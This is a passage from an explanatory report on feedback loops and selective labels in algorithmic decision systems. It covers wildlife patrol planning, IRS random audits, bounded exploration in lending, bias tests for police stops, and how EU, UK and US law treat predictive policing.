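Old records need careful treatment because rangers prefer to patrol places where they expect to find snares. If the LIZARD algorithm counted all those visits, its uncertainty would be higher for the less familiar places, and it would spend its first weeks in ones with few snares. It therefore uses the average results of past patrols but ignores their number when it calculates uncertainty.

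Xu and colleagues tested LIZARD on a simulation of Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia. They trained a model on the park's patrol records to predict whether rangers would find poaching in each square, then treated its predictions as the truth. LIZARD started with about two months of simulated records. In the table, 0 is the score of a fixed plan based on those records and 100 is the score of the best possible plan. CUCB works like LIZARD but does not use similarity between squares.

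| Squares and ranger teams | LIZARD after 200 days | LIZARD after 500 days | CUCB after 200 days | CUCB after 500 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 squares, 1 team | 79.5 | 93.1 | 45.0 | 57.1 |
| 25 squares, 5 teams | 61.4 | 70.6 | 49.5 | 68.3 |
| 100 squares, 5 teams | 74.7 | 82.7 | 25.5 | 50.9 |
| 100 squares, 10 teams | 56.8 | 71.9 | 35.5 | 49.4 |

An earlier algorithm for protecting wildlife, MINION, scored below zero in every setting, meaning that rangers using it for a year and a half would have done worse than rangers who never explored. LIZARD's scores were lower on artificial data, between 38 and 55 after 500 days.

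The simulation has two weaknesses. Its poachers do not react to patrols, and its ground truth comes from what rangers found rather than from how many snares were there. A place where snares are hard to see would look safe, and LIZARD would learn to avoid it.

Xu and colleagues originally planned some patrols solely to collect data where the model was most uncertain. Conservation experts told them that rangers could not spare patrols for this while poachers were killing animals, so the researchers focused on limiting losses in the early months as well as in the long run. They cite successful field tests of earlier patrol-planning systems, but LIZARD itself had been tested only in simulation when they published. None of the work cited here reports a field trial since.

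### Random audits of tax returns

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has kept audits for learning separate from audits for enforcement. Its operational audits target returns that probably understate the tax due, while its National Research Program audits a random sample drawn from groups of taxpayers with similar incomes and tax credits. The programme began in 2001 and was the first such study since 1988, according to Accounting Today's *National Research Program Provides Tax Gap Measure*. The IRS uses the results to estimate the tax gap, the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay on time.

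The IRS also uses the random sample to train a scoring system that helps choose operational audits. Because the IRS does not train the system on the operational audits themselves, auditing many restaurants this year does not by itself raise restaurants' scores next year. This largely prevents the feedback loop seen in policing.

Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, worked with the IRS to test whether one programme could do both jobs. They used the random audits from 2006 to 2014, so they knew the result for every return. Each year an algorithm chose 600 returns from more than 10,000 and received only those audits' results. The results arrived a year late, as they often do in practice, so the algorithm chose at random for the first two years. The researchers ran each method on 20 subsets of the data.

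Their own method, adaptive bin sampling, predicts how much extra tax each audit would bring in and groups returns with similar predictions. It then draws returns at random, with a higher chance for groups with higher predictions. Because every return's chance of selection is known, the method can weight the results with the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which Ensign and colleagues also used to explain their filter.

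The table shows the extra tax found over nine years, the error in estimated underpayment and the share of audits that found less than $200.

| Method | Extra tax found | Average error | Spread of the error (standard deviation) | Audits that found almost nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All audits at random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predictions only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
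| Highest predictions, plus some random audits | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive bin sampling, favouring revenue | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Adaptive bin sampling, favouring accuracy | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

Targeting more than tripled the tax found. The targeted methods differed too little in revenue to say with confidence which raised more, but their estimates of underpayment differed greatly in accuracy. Choosing only the highest predictions gave an estimate that was wrong by 16 percent on average. Making about a tenth of the audits random reduced that error to 6 percent.

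Adaptive bin sampling removed almost all the average error, but single estimates varied widely. For a single year's estimate from 600 audits, the typical error, which combines the average error with the spread, was 25 to 31 percent. Targeting with some random audits was biased, but its typical error was only about 10 percent. Henderson and colleagues still prefer adaptive bin sampling because public agencies often need estimates with no systematic error. Errors in either direction tend to cancel out over several years, whereas a model's bias may not.

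Pure targeting found the most tax, which is surprising because it never explores on purpose. The researchers suggest that it audited unfamiliar cases by accident, because its predictions were often wrong and the available returns changed every year. They warn that this accidental exploration might not be enough when an agency chooses from millions of returns.

Deliberate exploration can also direct audits to the wrong people. One method in the study gave priority to returns with uncertain predictions, much as LIZARD gives priority to unfamiliar squares. It audited more people with incomes above $1 million than pure targeting did, without finding more tax. The researchers think this was because the model's predictions of extra tax were less certain for people with high incomes. Some of that uncertainty may come from a lack of data and some from variation that more data would not remove, and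 the method could not separate the two.

A random sample can also show whether an agency treats groups differently. Suppose random audits find that equal shares of Black and white taxpayers understate their tax by similar amounts, but operational audits reach Black taxpayers at twice the rate. Differences in underreporting then cannot explain the gap. Operational audits alone could not show this, because they provide no data on people the agency did not audit. Henderson and colleagues note that the IRS may not hold data on race, so researchers would have to estimate it from other information.

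### The shrinking research sample

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, traced the size of the research sample in GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024):

| Tax year | Approximate number of returns |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 45,000 |
| 2006–2015 | 12,500 to 14,200 |
| 2016 | 3,400 |
| 2017 and 2018 | 4,000 |
| 2019 | 8,000 |
| 2020 | 1,500 |
| 2021 | 4,000 |

The IRS attributed the cuts to declining resources, and officials expected the sample to stay at 4,000. The agency also began using machine-learning models to help select the sample, for half the returns in 2019 and all of them from 2020. For 1,500 of the returns, the models form groups according to how much an audit might reveal about new or rarely seen errors, and the IRS draws at random from each group. It picks the other 2,500 from returns whose filers likely owe much more tax than they reported.

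This is close to the combined programme that Henderson and colleagues studied, and it has the same trade-off. It may reveal more about high earners, but the sample now includes fewer than 500 returns that claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers, down from more than 2,500. Cutting a simple random sample from 14,200 returns to 1,500 would roughly triple the sampling error. GAO found that the IRS had dropped the old method before evaluating the new one and had no plan for the evaluation.

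Even random audits miss some errors, so the IRS adjusts its estimates for them. This raises the estimate of individual underreporting from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. Almost half of the final figure therefore depends on an assumed probability that examiners find an error.

By 2026 the IRS's tax gap estimates were badly out of date. Johnson reports in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* that an update due in autumn 2025 had still not appeared, and that the existing projections rest partly on audits of returns from 2014 to 2016. The head of the IRS had questioned how useful the estimates were.

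The agency has also lost many of its auditors. Holtzblatt told Congress in *The State of Federal Tax Administration in 2026* (2026) that 19 percent of the agency's staff had left by October 2025. Partnership audits fell 76 percent between 2023 and 2025, according to NPR's *The IRS slashed its staff. One result?* (2026). CFO Brew's *IRS audit revenue fell 35 percent in FY 2025* reported that a House committee had advanced a further cut of almost $1.4 billion in enforcement.

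The IRS's chief told lawmakers that technology was making the agency's targeting more efficient. Outsiders have little evidence for judging that claim. In June 2026, GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* still listed a request that the IRS evaluate the models it uses to choose high-income returns.

By mid-April 2026, 25 million people had claimed a new tax deduction for overtime pay, far more than Holtzblatt's research centre had expected, and she suspects widespread errors. Because of the delay, reliable data on compliance will not arrive before the deduction expires at the end of 2028.

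### Limits on how far to explore

Unlimited exploration can be very expensive. Guaranteeing equal chances of detection, for instance, can mean sending large numbers of officers to one district after another. *Adaptive Data Debiasing through Bounded Exploration* (2021) proposed limiting how far an institution departs from its usual decisions. Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh (2025) developed the idea further in *Adaptive bounded exploration and intermediate actions for data debiasing*.

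Their main example is a bank that lends only to applicants with credit scores above a cut-off. The bank never sees whether people with lower scores would have repaid, so it overestimates the typical scores of both people who repay and people who default. Lending to a few rejected applicants would correct this, but loans to people with very low scores are likely to fail. The bank therefore also sets a lower limit. It always lends above the cut-off, never lends below the lower limit, and lends with a small probability in between.

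The bank picks a reference point in its current estimate of how defaulters' scores are distributed. It then sets the lower limit so that it expects as many defaulters between the lower limit and the reference point as between the reference point and the cut-off. If the cut-off is at the 80th percentile of that distribution and the reference point at the 60th, the lower limit is at the 40th. If more than half of the defaulters in new data from this range score below the reference point, the estimate was too high, and the bank moves the reference point down. A reference point at the 50th percentile would put the lower limit at the 20th, and the bank would learn faster but make more bad loans.

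Yang and colleagues proved that the estimates converge to the truth if the distributions have a single peak and only one unknown parameter, and if the cut-off stays between the reference points for people who default and people who repay. In their simulations, exploring without a lower limit corrected the estimates faster and led to fewer wrong decisions in total. Bounded exploration did better only when they weighted mistakes far from the cut-off much more heavily. A lower limit is therefore worthwhile if those mistakes do disproportionate harm.

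They also tested cheaper ways to learn, such as offering a small loan to someone who asked for a large one. Some people who repay a small loan would default on a large one, so the bank learns more slowly, but it can lose less money overall. A tax agency could similarly ask for one receipt by letter before starting a full audit.

The idea is harder to apply to patrols. A lower limit on forecast crime would exclude the districts with the lowest forecasts, some of which may look quiet only because officers never go there. The bank can draw conclusions about applicants below its limit because it assumes a shape for the whole distribution. A police force would need an equally strong assumption about districts it does not visit.

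### Who pays for the information

Random IRS audits take time and money from honest taxpayers so that the agency can learn. In a study by Henderson and colleagues, 53 percent of random audits found almost nothing, compared with 36.5 percent of fully targeted ones. At 600 audits a year, that difference is about 100 more audits that find almost nothing. Henderson and colleagues also cite work suggesting that such audits can make people less compliant later.

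Targeting without exploration also burdens people, though less visibly. More than a third of the targeted audits also found almost nothing. If a model overrates the risk of one kind of taxpayer, honest people of that kind face needless audits every year, and there is no random sample to reveal the error. If it underrates another kind, everyone else pays for the missing tax. In policing, victims in a neglected district suffer offences that never reach the records.

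A small amount of exploration can waste little effort by comparison. In the same study, adding some random audits to the targeted ones led to about eleven more fruitless audits a year out of 600, and it cut the average error in the estimate from 16 to 6 percent. This is a strong argument for random audits, and an even stronger one for sending rangers into unfamiliar forest, where a fruitless search wastes time but does not intrude on anyone.

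The case for exploration is much weaker for police stops than for lending or parole. Exploration in lending and parole gives people loans or release they would otherwise have been denied, whereas an exploratory stop burdens someone who would otherwise have been left alone. Exploration in parole can still harm others if a released prisoner commits a new crime.

The law also treats stops differently from audits. A tax agency may audit a return without any sign that something is wrong, but police in the United States generally need reasonable suspicion of a particular person before stopping them. Collecting data for a model does not meet that standard. Courts allow some exceptions, such as sobriety checkpoints that stop drivers in a fixed pattern.

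Individual taxpayers do not consent to audits, but lawmakers can authorise a random programme in which everyone who files a return has some chance of selection. Police who explored by stopping people in a few neglected neighbourhoods would concentrate the burden there. Purves's condition that the affected community should agree to risky policing would be hard to meet, because much of the benefit would go to people elsewhere.

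Police stops also do a different kind of harm from audits. An audit can be stressful and expensive, but the taxpayer usually has time to answer and can appeal. A stop happens on the spot, in many countries with an armed officer, and can end in a search, an arrest or the use of force. A government could compensate people for the trouble of a random audit, but compensation could not undo an injury or death caused by a random stop.

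A force can avoid most of these problems by randomly varying where officers patrol, without telling them to stop anyone. Pittsburgh's experiment with alternating patrols came close to this. But patrols like these produce fewer records. The Pittsburgh patrols led to almost no arrests, so software that learns from arrests would get very little data from them.

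## Testing a system that sees only its own enforcement outcomes

Developers usually test a forecast by comparing it with what happens next. In policing, they compare it with the next batch of police records, but the forecast influenced where officers were when they made those records.

### Why a forecast can confirm itself

Districts A and B from the earlier example each have 100 offences a week. With nine patrols in A and one in B, the police record about 37 offences in A and 5 in B. Software that learns from these records will forecast that 88 percent of crime will happen in A. If the police divide their patrols the same way next week, about 88 percent of the new records will come from A, and the forecast will look almost perfect even though half the crime is in B.

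If the police had started with nine patrols in B and one in A, the software would have forecast that 88 percent of crime would occur in B, and it would have passed the same test. An analyst who correctly predicted 100 offences in each district would fail, because the actual records fall short of that prediction by 63 in A and 95 in B. Testing on held-out records does not help, since the same patrols produced them.

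The scores that police researchers use have this fault too. The simplest is the hit rate, the share of recorded crimes that fall inside the forecast area. Software can raise its hit rate by flagging more of the city, so researchers often divide by the share of the city it flagged. The result is the prediction accuracy index:

$$\frac{n/N}{a/S}$$

Here $n$ is the number of recorded crimes in the flagged area, $N$ is the number in the whole city, $a$ is the size of the flagged area and $S$ is the size of the city. Flagging places at random would give an average index of 1. If A and B are the same size and the software flags A, its hit rate is 88 percent and its index is 0.88/0.5, or 1.76. If true crime were used instead of recorded crime, the hit rate would be 50 percent and the index would be 1. The index corrects for the size of the flagged area but not for the number of officers in it.

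For offences that patrols prevent, the score can be too low instead. If the software correctly picks a street where burglars plan to strike and a patrol car scares them off, the test counts the forecast as a miss. The Los Angeles trial avoided this by scoring forecasts that officers had not seen. That removes the effect of the day's forecast, but not any bias that earlier policing left in the records.

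### Selective labels

Researchers call the wider problem selective labels. A label is the outcome a model is meant to predict, and here it exists only for cases that someone chose to act on. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail, where a tool that predicts missed court dates or new crimes can be tested only on defendants whom judges released.

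Suppose a court sees 100 young defendants. Forty have a supportive family, and 10 percent of them would reoffend if released, compared with half of the other 60. The judges can see who has family in the courtroom, and they release only those 40, of whom four reoffend. A tool trained on these outcomes without data on families will give every young defendant a 10 percent risk, and testing it on the released defendants will confirm that figure. If the court then relies on the tool and releases all 100, 34 will reoffend.

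Doctors call a version of this problem verification bias, which arises when only some patients get the definitive test for a disease. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) cites research showing that evaluating a model only on patients with known outcomes can give a badly wrong estimate of how it will perform on everyone else. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the core difficulty as having to evaluate a new system with data from the decision process it is supposed to improve.

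Retraining on the same kind of data may not correct the error. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) proves that a model that learns only from accepted cases can end up arbitrarily far from the model it should settle on. In the paper's example, the model accepts only one kind of case, and those cases all have the same outcome, so no new record can contradict the model.

De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that weighting and other standard corrections often fail here, even if the data include everything the decision-maker knew. Some kinds of case, such as districts without patrols, may have no outcomes to weight. They propose using cases on which experts consistently agree. This is reasonable if the experts are usually right, but police commanders may all avoid a district because they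 have read the same records.

### Partial remedies

Researchers can recover some of the missing outcomes by comparing strict and lenient decision-makers. Suppose a court randomly assigns 100 cases to each judge. A lenient judge releases 90 defendants, of whom 18 reoffend, and a strict judge releases 70, of whom 12 reoffend. Researchers can then use a risk tool to select 20 of the lenient judge's 90 for detention. If nine of those 20 reoffended, then nine of the 70 people the tool would have released also reoffended, three fewer than under the strict judge.

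Random assignment makes the two caseloads comparable. But nobody knows how the ten people the lenient judge detained would have behaved if released. The result reflects the combined decisions of the judge and the tool, unless the tool would have detained the same ten.

A police force could compare officers who search many drivers with officers who search few, if it assigned them to shifts at random. It would also have to assume that the officers differ only in whom they search. If those who search more people also search more thoroughly, they will find more partly because of their thoroughness. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) works out what such comparisons can establish, and calls the assumptions needed for an exact measure of accuracy overly strong. The method provides no information about places that every officer avoids.

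Researchers who don't want to make strong assumptions can calculate upper and lower bounds on the reoffending rate. Suppose a tool would release 600 defendants. Judges released 500 of them, and 50 reoffended. Judges detained the other 100. If none of those 100 would have reoffended, the rate for all 600 is 8.3 percent, and if all of them would have, it is 25 percent. This range assumes only that the court learns of every new crime by the people it released. If judges tended to detain riskier defendants, so that the 100 detained are at least as risky as the 500 released, the lower bound rises to 10 percent.

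Bounds are much less useful for patrols, because the number of missed offences has no natural limit. The records show at least 37 offences in A and at least 5 in B, so A's share of crime could be almost anything. If the police assume that they discover between 4 and 50 percent of offences in each district, then A has between 74 and 925 offences and B has between 10 and 125. A's share then lies between 37 and 99 percent, a range that includes both the software's 88 percent and the true 50 percent.

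The same problem affects measures of bias. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) points out that without further assumptions, selective labels are not enough to determine a model's average error or the differences in error between groups. It proposes predicting the missing outcomes from the known ones, which works only if the cases without outcomes resemble recorded cases in every way relevant to the prediction.

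Randomly chosen checks, such as random tax audits, need fewer assumptions. In randomly selected weeks, the police could send one patrol to A and one to B. Each patrol would record about five offences a week. After ten such weeks, the two patrols would have about 100 records, and A's share would probably be between 40 and 60 percent. That is enough to reject a forecast of 88 percent.

Like Ensign and colleagues' filter, these checks depend on patrols finding offences equally well in both districts. Officers also have to carry out the checks as planned. If they leave B early because it seems quiet, they bias the sample again.

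Some outcomes cannot be checked. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) deals with patients whose treatment decisions made it impossible to observe whether they would have recovered. It scores the model against known outcomes where they exist and against doctors' estimates for the other patients. Police commanders could estimate crime in districts they rarely patrol, but their estimates would probably be based on the records being tested.

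### The outcome test for bias

The outcome test, proposed by the economist Gary Becker, appears to avoid the problem of missing data because it uses only people whom the police searched. If officers search one group on weaker evidence than another, they should find contraband less often when they search that group. A lower success rate is therefore a sign of bias against the group.

The trouble is that bias concerns borderline cases, whereas the success rate is an average over all cases. Suppose officers can judge exactly how likely each driver is to be carrying contraband, and the drivers in groups X and Y are as follows:

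| Chance of carrying contraband | Drivers in group X | Drivers in group Y |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100 | 25 |
| 25% | 100 | 100 |
| 10% | 40 | 40 |

The police search any driver, in either group, who has at least a 20 percent chance of carrying contraband. They search 200 drivers in group X and find contraband on 105, a success rate of 52.5 percent. In group Y they search 125 and find it on 45, or 36 percent. The outcome test wrongly indicates bias against Y because group X has more drivers who are obviously worth searching.

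Now suppose the police become biased against group X and also search its 40 drivers who each have a 10 percent chance of carrying contraband. They find four more people with contraband, and the success rate for X falls to 109 out of 240, or about 45 percent. This is higher than the rate for Y, so the test still wrongly indicates bias against Y.

A correct test would compare the least suspicious drivers whom police searched in each group, whose risk was 10 percent in X and 25 percent in Y. Records rarely identify these drivers. In *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2017) instead jointly estimated the standard of evidence police applied to each group and the distribution of risk within it. They applied this method to 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina and found that the ordinary outcome test could mislead in practice.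 Their method assumes a general form for the distribution of risk, which nobody observes directly.

The same gap between averages and borderline cases affects patrols. A force that compared averages would underestimate how much it could gain by moving a patrol from A to B. In the example, patrols in A add an average of 4.1 records each and the single patrol in B adds 5, a difference of 0.9. Moving the ninth patrol from A to B would lose 3.3 records and add 4.75, a net gain of 1.45.

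### Records that begin with a stop

Stop records leave out everyone officers saw but did not stop. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) showed in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* how this omission can hide bias in what officers do after a stop.

Suppose officers see 1,000 white and 1,000 Black pedestrians who behave in the same way. In each group, 100 people do something that looks serious and another 100 cross the road illegally. Officers stop everyone in the first category, but among those who cross illegally they stop only the Black pedestrians. The outcomes are:

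| People stopped | Number stopped | Number on whom officers used force |
|---|---|---|
| White, serious conduct | 100 | 20 |
| Black, serious conduct | 100 | 30 |
| Black, crossing illegally | 100 | 10 |

The stop records contain 20 uses of force in 100 stops of white people and 40 in 200 stops of Black people. Both rates are 20 percent, so an analyst would find no difference, even though officers used force on twice as many Black pedestrians and used it on them more often than on white pedestrians when the conduct was equally serious. The extra stops of Black people for trivial conduct lowered their average rate.

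An analyst could limit the comparison to stops for similar conduct, but officers write the descriptions of that conduct, and those descriptions may be incomplete. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo proved that if police discriminate when choosing whom to stop, nobody can determine the amount of bias in the use of force from stop records without strong, untestable assumptions. They derived bounds on that bias, reanalysed earlier results, and found that the usual method can severely underestimate bias or miss it entirely.

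Correcting for selection bias in a later decision does not remove the bias from an earlier one. *Fair and Effective Policing for Neighborhood Safety* treats the decision to search a driver as a source of selection bias and tries to predict what searches of all the drivers in its data would find. If those data contain only drivers whom police had already stopped, the bias in the stops remains. The Florida study of Lyft drivers avoided this problem by using phone data.

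### Outside sources

Since police records alone cannot separate crime from detection, a proper test needs a source that does not depend on where patrols went. No single outside source covers every offence:

| Source | Offences it can help to check | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Victim surveys | Burglary, theft, robbery and assault | Homicide, crimes against businesses, and offences without a direct victim, such as carrying a weapon |
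| Anonymous surveys about people's own conduct | Drug use, drug selling and drunk driving | Offences people conceal, and usually the place of the offence |
| Emergency calls | Fights, gunfire and break-ins | Offences nobody notices or reports, including most private drug deals |
| Hospital and ambulance records | Violence that causes injury | Threats, theft, burglary, weapon carrying, and injured people who avoid treatment |

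Victim surveys also have too few respondents to check a forecast for a single block. They share some of the under-reporting found in police data, so Zilka and colleagues expected their estimates of unrecorded crime to be too low.

Emergency calls are available every day and for exact locations, but they are the least independent source in the table. Residents' trust in the police affects whether they call, and Jabri found that calls about gunshots rose where officers received a forecast. If the software already uses the calls as an input, testing it against them partly reuses the training data.

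Hospital data are better for serious violence, because injured people need treatment whatever they think of the police. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, 2026) cites research that combined police, hospital and ambulance data to find places with persistent violence. If ambulances collected equal numbers of assault victims in A and B, a forecast that put 88 percent of assaults in A would be hard to defend. The hospital would have to know where each assault happened, since the locations of victims' homes or of hospitals would be of little use.

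Weapon carrying and street drug dealing are especially prone to feedback. They are also the hardest to check, because no source in the table reliably shows where they happen.

### What EU law requires

Article 15(4) of the European Union's AI Act explicitly covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on sale or into service. Developers must eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must take suitable measures against any such loop.

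The condition that a system continues to learn could exclude some software that creates feedback loops. The Los Angeles formula would still react to each day's new records even if its developers never re-estimated its parameters, and a vendor might argue that such a system no longer learns. The European Union's Act also has a separate rule that covers biases in the data behind high-risk systems, especially where outputs influence later inputs.

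Both rules apply only to high-risk systems, and ordinary place-based software probably will not be classified as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) exclude software that predicts where and when burglaries are likely, if it does not link predictions to identifiable people. They also exclude systems that give neighbourhoods a crime score without profiling individuals. If the final guidelines keep this reading, Article 15(4) will not apply to a product like PredPol, although such products are a standard example of a feedback loop. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a software vendor's guide, reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

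Article 5(1)(d) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that rely solely on profiling or on personality traits and characteristics to predict whether a person will commit a crime. It allows systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. FPF's *Red lines under the EU AI Act* stresses that the article does not ban crime forecasting in general.

*EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* states that place-based prediction falls outside the ban. One example is a system that scores parts of a city from past crime rates to help police decide where to send patrols. The ban could apply, however, if an area's score becomes part of a person's profile, as when software rates someone as a likely offender solely through profiling that includes the fact that they live in a high-crime area. *Guidelines on Prohibited AI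 Practices* (Pingen, 2025) notes that the Commission's guidelines are not binding.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules. The dates that matter for policing are now:

| Rule | Date |
|---|---|
| Article 5(1)(d), the ban on certain predictions about individuals | Has applied since 2 February 2025 |
| Rules for high-risk systems in listed areas such as law enforcement, including Article 15(4) | Apply from 2 December 2027 |
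| Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities that were already in use | 2 August 2030 |

The European Union attributed the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national oversight. The same law allows developers and users of systems outside the high-risk category to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It specifically mentions systems whose outputs influence their later inputs. A police force could therefore test place-based software for racial bias with data it might otherwise be unable to use, but the provision does not require it to.

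In the student paper *Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems*, Deman (2026) argues that the EU AI Act leaves a gap in its coverage of emergent bias, which appears only after people start using a system. Deman sees the Act as a product-safety law that reduces technical bias, while other EU law determines whether discrimination has occurred. That other law still applies to place-based software even when the AI Act's high-risk rules do not.

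### The United Kingdom and the United States

Britain has no equivalent of Article 15(4). Its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, under which public bodies publish how and why they use algorithms, is not compulsory for police forces. Jorgensen and colleagues report that police forces had published only two records under it as of 2025. National police guidance advises forces to look for racial differences when they evaluate AI but gives little detail on how to do so. Forces rarely carry out or publish such evaluations.

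British police forces have a general duty under the Equality Act 2010 to consider how their decisions affect different groups. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled that the force had breached this duty because it had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The same reasoning could require a force to examine its crime forecasts, though the case did not concern them.

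Jorgensen and colleagues also asked 30 police officers, community representatives and academics to discuss 13 uses of AI in policing. The three groups that rated hotspot prediction all called it medium risk, meaning it should be used only in specific contexts and with rigorous checks. Participants repeatedly asked whether a tool works at all, which cannot be determined from self-confirming accuracy scores.

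The United States has no national law on feedback loops in policing software. A 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office required federal agencies to test high-impact AI before using it and to monitor it afterwards, but it does not bind local police departments. Those departments must follow the Constitution, civil rights law and any state or city rules. Santa Cruz, California, for example, banned predictive policing in 2020 but lets its city council approve exceptions.

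### Whether an agency could show compliance from its own records

Suppose a regulator asked the police in districts A and B to prove that their forecasts do not distort the data used for later forecasts. The police could show an excellent hit rate, but it would not prove this.

The force could run a better test by rerunning the software without the incidents that officers discovered themselves. If A's forecast fell sharply, those incidents had been driving it. If it hardly changed, the force would have some evidence against a feedback loop from officers' discoveries, though differences in public reporting could still bias the forecast. The force would need records that separate discovered from reported incidents and a log of where patrols actually went. The Markup had difficulty obtaining such logs, which suggests that outsiders could seldom repeat the test.

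Evidence of this kind might be enough for a rule like Article 15(4), which requires developers to reduce the risk as far as possible but does not require them to prove that the forecasts match true crime. A police force could not prove that with records from its usual patrols. It would have to send some patrols to randomly chosen places and use an outside source to check that officers find a similar share of the offences in each district.
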